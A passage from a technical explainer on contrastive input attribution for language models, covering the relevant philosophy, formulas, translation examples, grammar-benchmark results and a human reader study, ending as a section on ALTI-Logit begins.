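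Eberle and colleagues also studied whether people explain things contrastively. They asked annotators to mark the words in 100 biographies that answered either a plain question, such as "why is this person described as a surgeon?", or a contrastive one, such as "why a surgeon rather than a physician?" Three people annotated each biography for each kind of question. The annotators marked an average of 8 words for the plain question and 4 for the contrastive one. In a surgeon's biography, for example, they marked "medical degree" only for the plain question, presumably because a physician would also have one.

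But the contrastive model maps didn't match the contrastive human answers any better. Across all occupations, ordinary and contrastive maps differed by at most 0.06 in their agreement with the human annotations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain contrastively by default, and that contrasting the classes makes little difference when there are few of them.

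The comparison with people can't detect whether a contrastive map is itself more concentrated, because Eberle and colleagues kept only as many top-scoring words in each map as people had marked. If people mark half as many words for the contrastive question, the map is cut to half as many too. The comparison also measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Still, if contrast made a big difference for classifiers with five classes, some of it should have been visible. They say that datasets with hundreds of closely related labels could give different results.

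Of the three models, T5 has the ordinary and contrastive maps that differ most, even though it chooses between the same five occupations. Its output layer may explain this. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had a classification layer with one output per class, whereas T5 learned to write the name of the class as text. T5's logit for a label therefore comes from the same layer as the logits of the whole vocabulary, and evidence that some label should come next can raise the logits of all the labels together. The output layer is probably not the full explanation, because T5 also has a different architecture, and GPT-2's maps differ more than RoBERTa's even though both models have a classification layer. But Eberle and colleagues similarly conclude that contrastive explanations are particularly useful for models that generate text.

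### Image classifiers with a hundred classes or more

Wang and Wang's experiments cover the range that Eberle and colleagues left out. In one example, the classifier assigns a photograph of a seabird a 73% probability of being a northern fulmar and a 22% probability of being a black-footed albatross. The logit heatmaps for the two species look nearly the same because both highlight the bird, so they are good evidence that the picture contains a seabird but help little in identifying the species.

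To measure this, they took five datasets of closely related classes (birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars, with 100 to 200 classes each) and selected images where the runner-up class had a probability above 10%. They kept only the regions that a heatmap marked as positive for a class, blurred the rest, and measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. For birds, with Grad-CAM, the runner-up's share was 29% at first. Keeping its positive regions raised this to 41% with the logit map and 78% with weighted contrast. Keeping only its negative regions should lower the share. It fell to 14% with weighted contrast, but rose to 42% with the logit map, about the same as when the positive regions were kept.

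*CASE* (2025) found the same weakness more widely. It measured how much the most important regions overlap between heatmaps of the same image for different classes, using five methods related to Grad-CAM, four networks and two datasets. Most of the methods failed to distinguish competing classes, even when the classes had little in common.

Wang and Wang also compared weighted contrast with simpler versions. Subtracting the average of the other 199 bird classes gave almost the same heatmap as the logit, as in the second row of the toy table. Subtracting only the strongest rival made the maps for the top two classes exact opposites, with no information about the third.

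Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), three students at KTH in Stockholm, repeated the experiments in *Reproducibility Review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They obtained similar numbers, but only after correcting an equation and learning from Wang and Wang that one experiment had used a limit on pixel changes three times the published value. Their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the originals, probably because the two groups drew them differently.

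Their main criticism is that the tests favour weighted contrast by construction. Every test judges a heatmap by its effect on the probability, and weighted contrast is the gradient of the probability up to a constant factor, so it would be strange if it lost to the gradient of the logit. I think this criticism is decisive for the experiment where Wang and Wang nudged every pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient. It is less damaging for the blurring test, because removing whole regions of an image is a much larger change than a gradient describes. The probability is also reasonable to measure if we want to explain why the model chose one class over the others.

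Wang and Wang used only images with a serious runner-up class. In their reproduction, Eriksson and colleagues also tested the remaining images, where the top class had 98.5% of the probability on average. On these, keeping the positive regions of either map had practically the same effect, though the negative regions still differed somewhat. They attribute this to the weights: when no rival stands out, the weights spread over many unlikely classes whose maps largely cancel out. Weighted contrast then behaves like subtracting a plain average, producing something close to the logit map. This finding is more worrying for language models than the reproduction's other one, because a language model is often this certain of its next token and has far more unlikely rivals.

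### Vocabulary size or live alternatives

A multiple-choice question is a useful test of whether vocabulary size itself causes the mixing. The model still has its full vocabulary, but only a few tokens have a real chance of coming next, and they differ only in which answer they stand for.

For another example with invented numbers, suppose an instruction to reply with a letter adds 15 to the logits of A, B, C and D, the content of the question adds 3 to B, and 50,000 other tokens have a logit of 0. The model gives B a probability of 87% and each of the other letters about 4%. The 50,000 other tokens together get less than 0.1%.

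| Attributed score for B | Instruction | Content of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 15 | 3 |
| Log-probability, gradient times input | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Log-probability, erasure | 7.7 | 1.25 |
| Log-probability, erasure, softmax over the four letters only | 0 | 1.25 |

The gradient of the log-probability gives nearly all the credit to the content, despite the huge vocabulary. Erasure gives most of it to the instruction, because without the instruction the model could write anything. If we compute the softmax over the four letters only, the instruction's erasure score drops to zero. So vocabulary size matters a great deal for erasure here but hardly at all for the gradient. The logit map is unhelpful whichever vocabulary we use, because the instruction supports all four letters equally.

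*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, recommends measuring the effects of individual model components in probabilities to separate effects on the answer letters from trends that affect the whole vocabulary. However, logits reveal components that push a particular answer down, which are hard to see in probabilities once that answer's probability is near zero.

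Neither log-probability score is wrong. The instruction is why the model wrote a letter at all, and the content is why that letter was B. Erasure mixes these two effects because it includes alternatives that become plausible only when we remove part of the prompt. The gradient avoids most of this mixing by leaving those alternatives out, but it gives almost no credit to words that have already completely determined a decision.

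The number of live alternatives can be measured by a model's "branching factor", which *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) defines as the effective number of plausible next tokens and calculates from the entropy of the model's output. For a single choice, the branching factor is the exponential of the entropy, so it equals 4 if four tokens are equally likely. In the "barking" example, making the vocabulary 26 times larger, from four tokens to 104, raises the branching factor only from 2.1 to 3.4.

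The mixing also depends on what the alternatives have in common, which the branching factor doesn't measure. Suppose one prompt leaves the model with four equally likely answer letters, and another leaves it with four equally likely verbs, "barks", "barked", "sleeps" and "slept". Both have a branching factor of 4 and the same vocabulary. For the letters, the gradient of the log-probability scores the evidence for one decision, but for the verbs it adds the evidence for the tense to the evidence for the action, and a reader can't separate the two.

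## Attributing the difference between two tokens

The main remedy for this mixing is contrastive attribution, which explains why the model wrote one token instead of another, such as "barking" instead of "crying". The chosen token is the target and the alternative is the foil. The attributed score is the difference between their logits, and any of the standard methods can divide it among the input tokens.

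### Lipton's account of contrastive explanation

Yin and Neubig take the idea from Peter Lipton's philosophy article *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), which starts from the view that we explain an event by giving its causes. But not every cause is a good explanation. A spark and the oxygen in the air both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. In a later article, *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that the right cause to cite depends on the comparison. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why India had a famine and other countries didn't.

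Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation: A Structural-Model Approach*, quotes Lipton's Difference Condition, under which explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Miller illustrates this with an image classifier that labels a bird as a crow. Its beak, feathers and feet are good evidence for "crow", but they don't explain why the label is "crow" rather than "magpie", because magpies have them too.

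Lipton was correcting an earlier account by David Lewis, who required only a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lewis explained why he visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford by citing Monash's invitation, which would not have caused a visit to Oxford. Lipton objected that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still meet this requirement but would no longer explain the choice.

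Another philosopher, Dennis Temple, argued that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that answering Temple's version would take a full explanation of P and another of not-Q, which is more than the questioner wants. The equivalent for a language model would be to show the complete heatmaps for "barking" and "crying" side by side and leave the reader to find the differences.

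### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives an edited prompt that shows how the input would have to change for the model to predict the foil, whereas a contrastive explanation gives scores for the original prompt.

In the toy table, erasing "dog" only ties "barking" with "crying". A counterfactual explanation would have to put "crying" ahead, perhaps by replacing "dog" with "baby". Erasing any single word would not tie "barking" with "walking", because "dog" and "stop" each account for half of the gap between them.

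*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) applies the counterfactual approach by searching for words whose masking makes a model's output less toxic. For a prompt about a little girl and her piglet, the model OLMo produced toxic text in 26 of 100 runs. Masking "piglet" reduced this to 1 in 100, and masking only "and" reduced it to 4 in 100. Both edits count as explanations because they bring the rate below the study's threshold of 5 in 100. This can help someone repair the prompt, but it doesn't show that "and" was evidence for toxic text.

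Methods for images divide in the same way. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) explains why a classifier chose "spoonbill" rather than "flamingo" by highlighting the bird's neck, without changing the picture. The paper contrasts this with earlier work that altered the picture until the label changed. Miller complains that most methods for answering "why not?" questions are counterfactual and make no explicit use of the difference between the two outcomes.

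Erasure can serve either purpose. Contrastive erasure changes the input only to measure how much each input token matters, whether or not the foil becomes more probable than the target.

### From classes to vocabulary tokens

The practice of contrasting outputs began with classifiers. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found that LRP heatmaps for an image classifier looked almost identical whichever class they explained, even for classes picked at random. To fix this, they made a second heatmap for an artificial opposite of the class and subtracted it from the first.

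Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, applied the idea to text classification. They project the model's internal representation of the text, $h$, so that it keeps only what separates two classes. If the last layer is linear, the scores of two classes with output vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ differ by $h \cdot (u_1 - u_2)$, so the projection only needs to keep the component of $h$ along $u_1 - u_2$. They remove a word or a more abstract concept from the input and measure how the model's preference between the two classes changes.

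Yin and Neubig applied the same kind of comparison to the tokens in a language model's vocabulary. They point out that both the inputs and the set of possible foils are much larger here, so methods that rerun the model on altered inputs can become impractical. They therefore wrote contrastive versions of two gradient methods as well as erasure.

### The formulas

Write $z_t$ for the target's logit and $z_f$ for the foil's. Each method from before now has $z_t - z_f$ as its attributed score. The contrastive gradient norm is

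$$S_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} (z_t - z_f) \rVert_1$$

Contrastive gradient times input is

$$S_i = \nabla_{x_i} (z_t - z_f) \cdot x_i$$

Contrastive erasure is

$$S_i = \big(z_t(x) - z_t(x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(z_f(x) - z_f(x_{\neg i})\big)$$

For the last two, a positive score means that the token favours the target over the foil, and a negative score means the reverse. For example, Tan and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B a request that forbade commas, and the model wrote one anyway. They attributed the difference between the comma (the target) and "and" (the foil), which would have avoided the mistake. The word "commas" in the instruction should have had a clearly negative score, but it had one only in the larger Qwen3-4B.

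### Why shared evidence cancels

Suppose we split each logit into a part $s$ that both tokens share and a part of its own:

$$z_t = s + d_t, \qquad z_f = s + d_f$$

Then $z_t - z_f = d_t - d_f$. The shared part is gone before the attribution method even starts, so a word that affects only $s$ gets a score of zero. The toy table shows the result for three foils:

| Input word | barking, not crying | barking, not walking | barking, not bark |
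|---|---|---|---|
| from | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| stop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Difference in logits** | **2** | **2** | **4** |

The ordinary map gave the same scores of 4, 2 and 1 whichever alternative the reader had in mind. With "crying" as the foil, only "dog" gets a score, because the choice depends on what dogs do. With "bark", only "from" gets one, because the choice is between verb endings. With "walking", both "dog" and "stop" get scores, because barking is typical of dogs and something people want to stop.

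The contrastive map compares only "barking" and "crying", so it leaves out whatever made both of them likely. The word "from" may have been important despite its zeros, because without it the model might have written neither token.

Real models rarely produce exact zeros. Erasing "from" could change how the model uses "dog", for example, which would affect the two logits differently. Rounding errors also matter more when we subtract two similar numbers. Tan and colleagues note that running a model at lower precision can shift the difference between two logits by about 0.5, and they analyse only pairs whose logits differ by more than 1.

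Cancellation also removes arbitrary shifts of all the logits, and it makes no difference whether we start from logits or log-probabilities. Both log-probabilities contain the same softmax denominator, so

$$\log p_t - \log p_f = z_t - z_f$$

The disagreement that Nguyen measured between logit maps and log-probability maps therefore can't arise for a contrast between two tokens.

Contrastive scores don't quite implement Lipton's condition, because the subtraction happens separately for each word. Suppose the prompt were "Can you stop the dog and the baby from", with "dog" adding 2 to "barking" and "baby" adding 2 to "crying". "Dog" would score 2 and "baby" −2, and the two verbs would be equally likely. The score for "dog" is correct, but there is no preference for "barking" for it to explain, just as the Monash invitation explains nothing if Oxford sent one too. A heatmap that shows only positive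 scores would hide the −2 for "baby". Lipton doesn't say how to treat several differences that work against each other, whereas contrastive attribution adds them up.

### When the result is the difference of two maps

The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so for gradient times input

$$\nabla_{x_i}(z_t - z_f) \cdot x_i = \nabla_{x_i} z_t \cdot x_i - \nabla_{x_i} z_f \cdot x_i$$

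The contrastive map is the ordinary map for "barking" minus the ordinary map for "crying". This also holds for erasure, for Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, and for LRP if it starts with the target's logit as positive relevance and the foil's as negative. In each case, swapping the target and foil reverses every sign in the map.

It also means contrasts can be combined. Subtracting the "walking" column of the table from the "crying" column gives 0, 1 and −1, which is the map for "walking" against "crying". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than a billion pairs, but the map for each pair is the difference between two of the same 50,000 ordinary maps. In these methods, contrast adds no information to the full set of ordinary maps, but it selects the part needed to answer a particular question.

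Gradient norms work differently because they discard the signs. Suppose an input token has an embedding with two entries, and the gradients are (3, 1) for the target's logit and (3, −1) for the foil's. Both gradients have an L1 norm of 4, so subtracting the ordinary maps gives 0 and misses the difference in the second entry. The contrastive norm subtracts the gradients first, which cancels the shared 3 and leaves (0, 2), with a norm of 2.

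A contrastive gradient norm also stays the same when we swap the target and foil, so it shows that an input token matters to the choice but not which of the two it favours. Yin and Neubig left this method out of their study with human readers for that reason.

### Why probabilities cancel less well

Yin and Neubig write their formulas in terms of the model's "output" for each token and give the logit as an example. Using probabilities instead can undo much of the benefit. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *The Unheard Alternative* with a model that translates English speech into French, Italian and Spanish. They wanted to know which parts of the audio led the model to choose, for example, the feminine "curiosa" over the masculine "curioso" when a speaker said "I was curious".

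They masked parts of the recording and measured the change in the target's probability minus the change in the foil's. When the target is much more likely than the foil, the foil's probability is so small that its changes hardly count. On English to French, the resulting maps had a correlation of 0.93 with the ordinary ones. Conti and colleagues instead used a score that Jacovi and colleagues had introduced, which is the target's share of the two probabilities:

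$$\frac{p_t}{p_t + p_f}$$

With this relative score, the correlation with the ordinary maps fell to 0.33. A deletion test also supports using it. When the 2% of the sound ranked highest by the probability difference was deleted, the model produced either of the two words in fewer than 20% of cases, so those parts mattered for producing the word at all. When the top 20% by the relative score was deleted, the model still produced one of the two words in more than 30% of cases.

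For single tokens, the softmax formula turns the relative score into

$$\frac{p_t}{p_t + p_f} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_t - z_f)}}$$

It depends only on the difference between the logits, so evidence that raises both equally cancels again. The toy model shows the effect under erasure, with "crying" as the foil:

| Attributed score | from | dog | stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "barking" | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
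| Difference of the two probabilities | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Relative score | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Difference of the two logits | 0 | 2 | 0 |

"From" supports both verbs equally but keeps most of its score when we subtract probabilities. So this criticism applies to differences of probabilities, not to the logit differences that Tan and colleagues use. The logit difference also has an advantage over the relative score, which barely changes once the target is far ahead.

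Conti and colleagues worked with probabilities partly because they were comparing whole words, which can consist of several tokens. This complicates the comparison. For example, the Italian masculine "professore" is also the beginning of the feminine "professoressa", so a method has to check that the word has ended before counting it as masculine.

### The cost of gradients and erasure

Gradient methods can score every input token for a single contrast with one forward pass and one backward pass, because the difference between two logits is one number. Erasure directly measures the effect of removing a token, which a gradient only approximates, but it needs an extra run for each token. The prompts that Tan and colleagues took from GAIA2, a test of AI agents, averaged 12,374 tokens. Erasure would need that many extra runs on average to explain a single mistake, while their version of LRP needs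 one backward pass.

Yin and Neubig computed 800 million contrastive explanations to find out which foils depend on similar evidence. Computing and grouping the explanations took about 48 hours on eight GPUs. They left out erasure because it was slower.

Erasure could in principle need fewer passes through the model than a gradient method, though, when there are many foils, such as the 10,000 per sentence that Yin and Neubig used. Each run with a token erased returns the logits of the whole vocabulary, so the same runs give the erasure scores for every possible foil. A gradient method normally needs another backward pass for each new foil.

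### Examples from translation

A translation model chooses each token using both the source sentence and the translation so far. Yin and Neubig apply the same formulas to both inputs. The table shows their five examples from MarianMT, an English-to-French system, with attributions computed by gradient times input.

| English source | French so far | Target and foil | French evidence in the contrastive map |
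|---|---|---|---|
| I ordered a new vase and it arrived today | J'ai commandé un nouveau vase et | "il", not "elle" | "nouveau vase" |
| You cannot bring your dog here | Vous ne pouvez pas amener | "votre", not "ton" | "Vous", "pouvez" |
| I liked school because I learned a lot there | J'aimais l'école parce que j' | "apprenais", not "ai" | "aimais" |
| They know what to do, I don't | Ils savent quoi faire, je ne | "sais", not "veux" | "savent" |
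| I like my old notebook better than my new notebook | J'aime mieux mon ancien carnet que mon nouveau | "carnet", not "ordinateur" | "carnet" |

In the first example, the model has to translate "it". French has no neutral pronoun for a vase, so the model must choose between the masculine "il" and the feminine "elle". The English word "vase" scores highly in both the ordinary and the contrastive map because "it" refers to the vase. English doesn't mark the gender of "vase", but the contrastive map also highlights "nouveau vase", where the adjective is masculine.

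In the second example, the ordinary map for "votre" highlights only English words. These are evidence that the next word should mean "your", but "ton" also means "your". "Votre" is the formal choice, and the evidence for it is the formal "Vous" and "pouvez" earlier in the French sentence. The third example concerns the form of the verb. "Apprenais" is in the same tense as "aimais", whereas "ai" would begin a different past tense.

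In all five examples, contrast highlights evidence in the French text. This makes sense because the English sentence largely determines the meaning, while the gender, formality and tense have to fit what the model has already written. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often contrastive maps are this clear.

### What the difference between two output vectors contains

In terms of the unembedding vectors, the attributed score is

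$$z_t - z_f = h \cdot (u_t - u_f)$$

The choice of foil therefore sets the direction $u_t - u_f$, and the attribution explains how far the hidden state points along it. Any component that $u_t$ and $u_f$ share cancels out.

The direction isolates a single property only if the tokens differ in that property alone. In "Yesterday the children were", comparing "were" with "was" should bring out "children", the evidence for the plural. Comparing it with "are" should bring out "Yesterday", the evidence for the past tense. But "is" differs from "were" in both number and tense, so a contrast with "is" would mix the two kinds of evidence again.

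With an unrelated foil, little cancels. If no word in the toy prompt supports a comma, the map for "barking" against the comma is 4, 2 and 1, the same as the ordinary map. Prabhushankar and colleagues describe the same problem in image classification. With a 1,000-class classifier and a picture of a bull mastiff, most of the 999 contrasts highlighted the dog's face, as the ordinary map did. Only the contrast with a similar breed, the boxer, highlighted a finer detail, the snout.

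Even closely matched tokens may differ in more than one way. One may be more common or have an extra meaning. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) compared differences between unembedding vectors in LLaMA-2. Differences that represented the same concept tended to point in similar directions, and those for different concepts were almost at right angles. This suggests that a well-chosen pair can separate one property from others, although the directions for the same concept were not identical.

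Researchers who want the direction of a concept therefore often average over many pairs. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) describes computing a direction for English versus Spanish from pairs such as "good" and "bueno", or "bad" and "malo", so that the peculiarities of each pair partly cancel. A contrast between just two tokens isn't averaged this way, so its scores also include any differences between them that are unrelated to the concept.

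The right angles are also weaker evidence than they seem in some of this work. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* measures angles after rescaling the vectors (whitening), and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that whitening can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular. The survey also points out that directions defined by word pairs apply, by construction, only to the final hidden state. Even if a pair differs in just one property and so gives the attribution method the right quantity to explain, the method still has to trace that quantity faithfully back through the layers to the input.

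## Tests of contrastive attribution on grammar and on human readers

Besides their translation examples, Yin and Neubig ran two larger tests of contrastive attribution in 2022. One checked whether contrastive maps highlight the word that determines which continuation is grammatical, and the other checked whether the maps help people predict a model's output. The models were small by current standards. Both tests used GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the grammar test also used GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion.

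### The grammar test

The sentences come from BLiMP (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs), which has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs each. Yin and Neubig say they chose 12 of these sets, but they report results for only 11. They gave the model the words before the point where the two sentences diverge, with the grammatical continuation as the target and the ungrammatical one as the foil. They wrote rules that use automatic parsing to mark the word that determines which continuation is grammatical.

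| Grammar | Prompt | Target and foil | Deciding word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pronoun agrees with its noun | Many teenagers were helping | "themselves", not "herself" | teenagers |
| Some verbs need a living thing | Amanda was respected by some | "waitresses", not "picture" | respected |
| A determiner agrees with its noun | Phillip was lifting this | "mouse", not "mice" | this |
| "Ever" needs a context such as negation | Even these trucks have | "often", not "ever" | Even |
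| A verb agrees with its subject | A sketch of lights | "doesn't", not "don't" | sketch |

They used three measures of how well a map agrees with the marked word. The dot product adds up the scores of the marked tokens. "Probes needed" counts how many tokens a reader would have to check, from the highest score down, to reach a marked one. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all sentences, of 1 divided by the rank of the first marked token.

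For example, suppose a map for "Tracy praises those lucky" ranks "lucky" first and "those" second. The deciding word is "those", which requires "guys" rather than "guy", so this sentence scores 1/2. If the deciding word ranks first in a second sentence and fourth in a third, the MRR is (1/2 + 1 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58. A perfect method would get 1, but random scores also do fairly well on short prompts, averaging (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.52 with four tokens and one deciding word.

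MRR is the best of the three measures for comparing methods. The dot product favours gradient norms, which are never negative, and the number of probes needed largely duplicates MRR. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) reused the test in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* and dropped both of these measures.

### Where contrast helped and where it hurt

Contrast raised the average MRR for all three attribution methods on both models, by 0.02 to 0.07. Contrastive erasure had the best averages, 0.65 on GPT-2 and 0.71 on GPT-Neo, compared with 0.58 and 0.59 for random scores. These average gains are modest, but the differences between the sets are much larger. The table shows seven of the sets for GPT-2. In each of the last three columns, the first number is for the ordinary map and the second is for the contrastive one.

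| Set | Average distance to deciding word | Random | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender | 2.9 | 0.72 | 0.48 → 0.81 | 0.47 → 0.79 | 0.76 → 0.96 |
| "Often", not "ever" | 3.2 | 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.79 | 0.46 → 0.76 | 0.56 → 0.68 |
| Verb needing a living thing | 3.3 | 0.38 | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.41 | 0.36 → 0.50 |
| Subject and verb with a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.58 → 0.62 | 0.37 → 0.63 | 0.43 → 0.50 |
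| Determiner, adjective, noun | 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.35 → 0.48 | 0.58 → 0.68 |
| Determiner, noun | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.60 → 0.41 | 0.98 → 0.60 | 0.60 → 0.36 |
| Subject, verb | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.95 → 0.91 | 0.94 → 0.89 | 0.72 → 0.84 |

The clearest gain is for gender agreement. In sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself", the ordinary gradient norm ranks the word that determines the pronoun's gender lower than random scores would, so it must systematically rank other words higher. Using the contrastive gradient norm raises the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of that word from 0.48 to 0.81.

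The contrastive map loses most clearly to the ordinary map when a determiner comes directly before its noun, where the MRR of gradient times input falls from 0.98 to 0.60. But a method that always gave the highest score to the previous word would get a perfect 1 on this set without detecting any grammar, so the 0.98 overstates how well the ordinary map detects agreement. When an adjective comes between the determiner and the noun, the determiner still decides the noun's number, but the ordinary map's MRR drops to 0.35, which is below random, while the contrastive map's drops only to 0.48.

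This only partly explains the poor result for contrast. "This" is the only evidence for "mouse" over "mice", so a good contrastive map should rank it first, but on GPT-2 contrastive erasure did worse than random. On GPT-Neo, contrast raised the MRR of erasure on the same set from 0.54 to 0.81, so the problem isn't inherent to contrast. But contrast also lowered GPT-Neo's MRR for gradient times input in 8 of the 11 sets, and the average rose only because of large gains in two others.

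Yin and Neubig report that contrast helps more when the deciding word is further away, and suggest that contrastive explanations capture longer-range context better. On GPT-2, the correlation between distance and the gain in MRR was 0.84 for gradient times input, 0.73 for the gradient norm and 0.62 for erasure. On GPT-Neo, the correlations were 0.56, 0.41 and −0.51 respectively. With 11 data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant, so only the GPT-2 correlations are significant.

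Even there, the pattern mostly depends on whether the deciding word is adjacent. Contrast improved all three methods in all seven sets where the deciding word was on average at least two tokens back. It made both gradient methods worse in the four sets where that word was usually the previous token. No set had an average distance above four tokens, so the test provides little evidence about long prompts.

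Contrast improved every method on every measure when GPT-2 preferred the grammatical token, but the results were mixed when it preferred the ungrammatical one. We would expect this if the maps are reasonably faithful. If a model prefers "himself" after "Katherine can't help", it may not have used "Katherine" much, so a map that still ranked the name first would be misleading.

### Whether the marked word is the right answer

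The rules assume that one word determines each choice, but this isn't always true. Ferrando and colleagues left out two of the subject-verb sets because many of their sentences begin with words such as "many" or "most". In "Many people have", the rule marks only "people", but "Many" also shows that the verb should be plural. A model could rely on "Many", and a map that correctly showed this would score lower.

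"Waitresses" and "picture" differ in number as well as in whether they name a living thing, so "some" could also affect the choice between them. *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the same prompt to separate the two decisions. "Some" explains "waitresses" over "waitress", while "respected" explains "waitress" over "pictures".

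The rule for "ever" is the most doubtful. "Even these trucks have ever slowed" is ungrammatical because it has no word like "not" or "never" to permit "ever". An attribution map can only score words that are present, so it can't mark the missing word as evidence. The rule marks "Even" instead, which gives the test a definite but probably wrong answer.

### The reader test

For the second test, Yin and Neubig recruited 10 graduate students in machine learning. For each question, the students saw a prompt and two possible next words, usually with a heatmap, and guessed which word GPT-2 had preferred. They then said whether the explanation had been useful. Half of the 20 word pairs came from BLiMP, such as "actor" and "actress", and half were words that GPT-2 often confused in Wikipedia text, such as "wine" and "grape".

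Each reader worked through 10 pairs with 40 sentences per pair, which gave 4,000 answers across all readers. GPT-2 had given the correct word the higher probability in exactly half of the sentences, so readers couldn't do well just by choosing the word that fitted best. The table gives the percentage of right answers, followed by how often readers rated the explanation useful.

| Explanation | All sentences | GPT-2 was correct | GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
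|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

Contrast added about 1.5 percentage points to the accuracy of both methods. The percentages are consistent with 800 answers per row, so the difference would be 12 or 13 answers. Yin and Neubig estimated the effect at 1.5 points using a mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for differences in readers' ability and in the difficulty of word pairs. The p-value was 0.050, at the usual threshold for significance.

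This is weak evidence. If we ignore who answered, the difference between the 1,600 answers given with ordinary maps and the 1,600 given with contrastive ones has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is larger than the difference itself. The answers also weren't independent. Each reader saw only one kind of explanation for a given word pair, so each row is based on about 20 combinations of a reader and a word pair. A few easy pairs in one row could produce a gap of this size.

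The regression is meant to correct for that, but its estimates conflict with the raw percentages when the sentences are split by whether GPT-2 was correct. It estimates a gain of 2.6 points where GPT-2 was correct (p = 0.005) and a slight loss where GPT-2 was wrong. Averaged over the two methods, raw accuracy instead fell from 78.6% to 78.0% where GPT-2 was correct and rose from 48.5% to 52.3% where it was wrong. Adjusting for readers and word pairs can reverse a raw difference, but the disagreement is another reason not to rely much on the 1.5 points.

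Readers' accuracy on GPT-2's mistakes matters more in practice, because people often want an explanation to understand or anticipate errors. On those sentences, readers scored close to chance (50%) whichever explanation they saw. They did worst on pairs such as "son" and "brother", where the prompt often contains no evidence for either word, and then no input attribution method can help much.

Making the erasure maps contrastive raised the share of "useful" ratings from 46.5% to 64.9%, while readers' accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. For gradient times input, contrast hardly changed the ratings. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since readers using contrastive erasure were right 70.5% of the time when they rated the map useful and 53.7% when they didn't.

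The test also suits contrastive maps by design, because readers had to choose between two words and the contrastive map compared exactly those two. The ordinary map explained the model's choice without reference to the alternative. This is a fair test of whether contrast helps with a contrastive question, but someone reading a chatbot's answer isn't shown two options and would have to think of the alternative first. In the classifier study by Eberle and colleagues, contrastive maps had no clear advantage even when annotators were asked a contrastive question.

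### How ALTI-Logit splits a logit

Ferrando and colleagues kept the contrast and proposed a better way to trace the difference in logits back to the input, called ALTI-Logit.

Because of a transformer's residual connections, the final hidden state is a sum: the last token's embedding $e$, plus the output $a^l$ of the attention step and the output $m^l$ of the feed-forward step in every layer $l$. Taking the dot product with the unembedding vector of a token $w$ splits its logit in the same way:

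$$z_w = e \cdot u_w + \sum_l a^l \cdot u_w + \sum_l m^l \cdot u_w$$

If we treat the attention weights as fixed, the attention output in layer $l$ is a sum of vectors $a^l_j$, one from each position $j$. So position $j$ adds $a^l_j \cdot u_w$ to the logit in that layer.

However, a position is not the same as an input token. After the first layer, the vector at each position already contains information from earlier tokens. ALTI, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, estimates these mixtures layer by layer. If $c^l_{ji}$ is the estimated share of input token $i$ in the vector at position $j$ when it enters layer $l$, the token's score is

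$$S_i = \sum_l \sum_j c^l_{ji} \, (a^l_j \cdot u_w)$$

In Ferrando and colleagues' example, the next token is "time", and the vectors at the second and third positions add 10 and 4 to its logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the vector at the second position and a quarter of the vector at the third, so its score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. A simpler version, which they call Logit, ignores how tokens mix within the vectors and credits each position's whole contribution to the token at that position. In both versions, a token's contrastive score is its score for the target minus its score for the foil.

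Arras and colleagues point out that ALTI-Logit doesn't divide the feed-forward terms $m^l$ among the input tokens, so part of the logit stays unattributed. This could matter for grammar, because Ferrando and colleagues found individual feed-forward units in GPT-2 that favour singular nouns after "this" or "that", and others that favour plural nouns after "these" or "those". Some of the effect of "this" therefore reaches the output through feed-forward terms that ALTI-Logit doesn't attribute to any token.

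### ALTI-Logit on the grammar test

Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on nine of the BLiMP sets and two others. The table shows some of the MRRs for contrastive maps on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The last row uses sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the model should write "Evelyn" next and the deciding word is the earlier "Evelyn".

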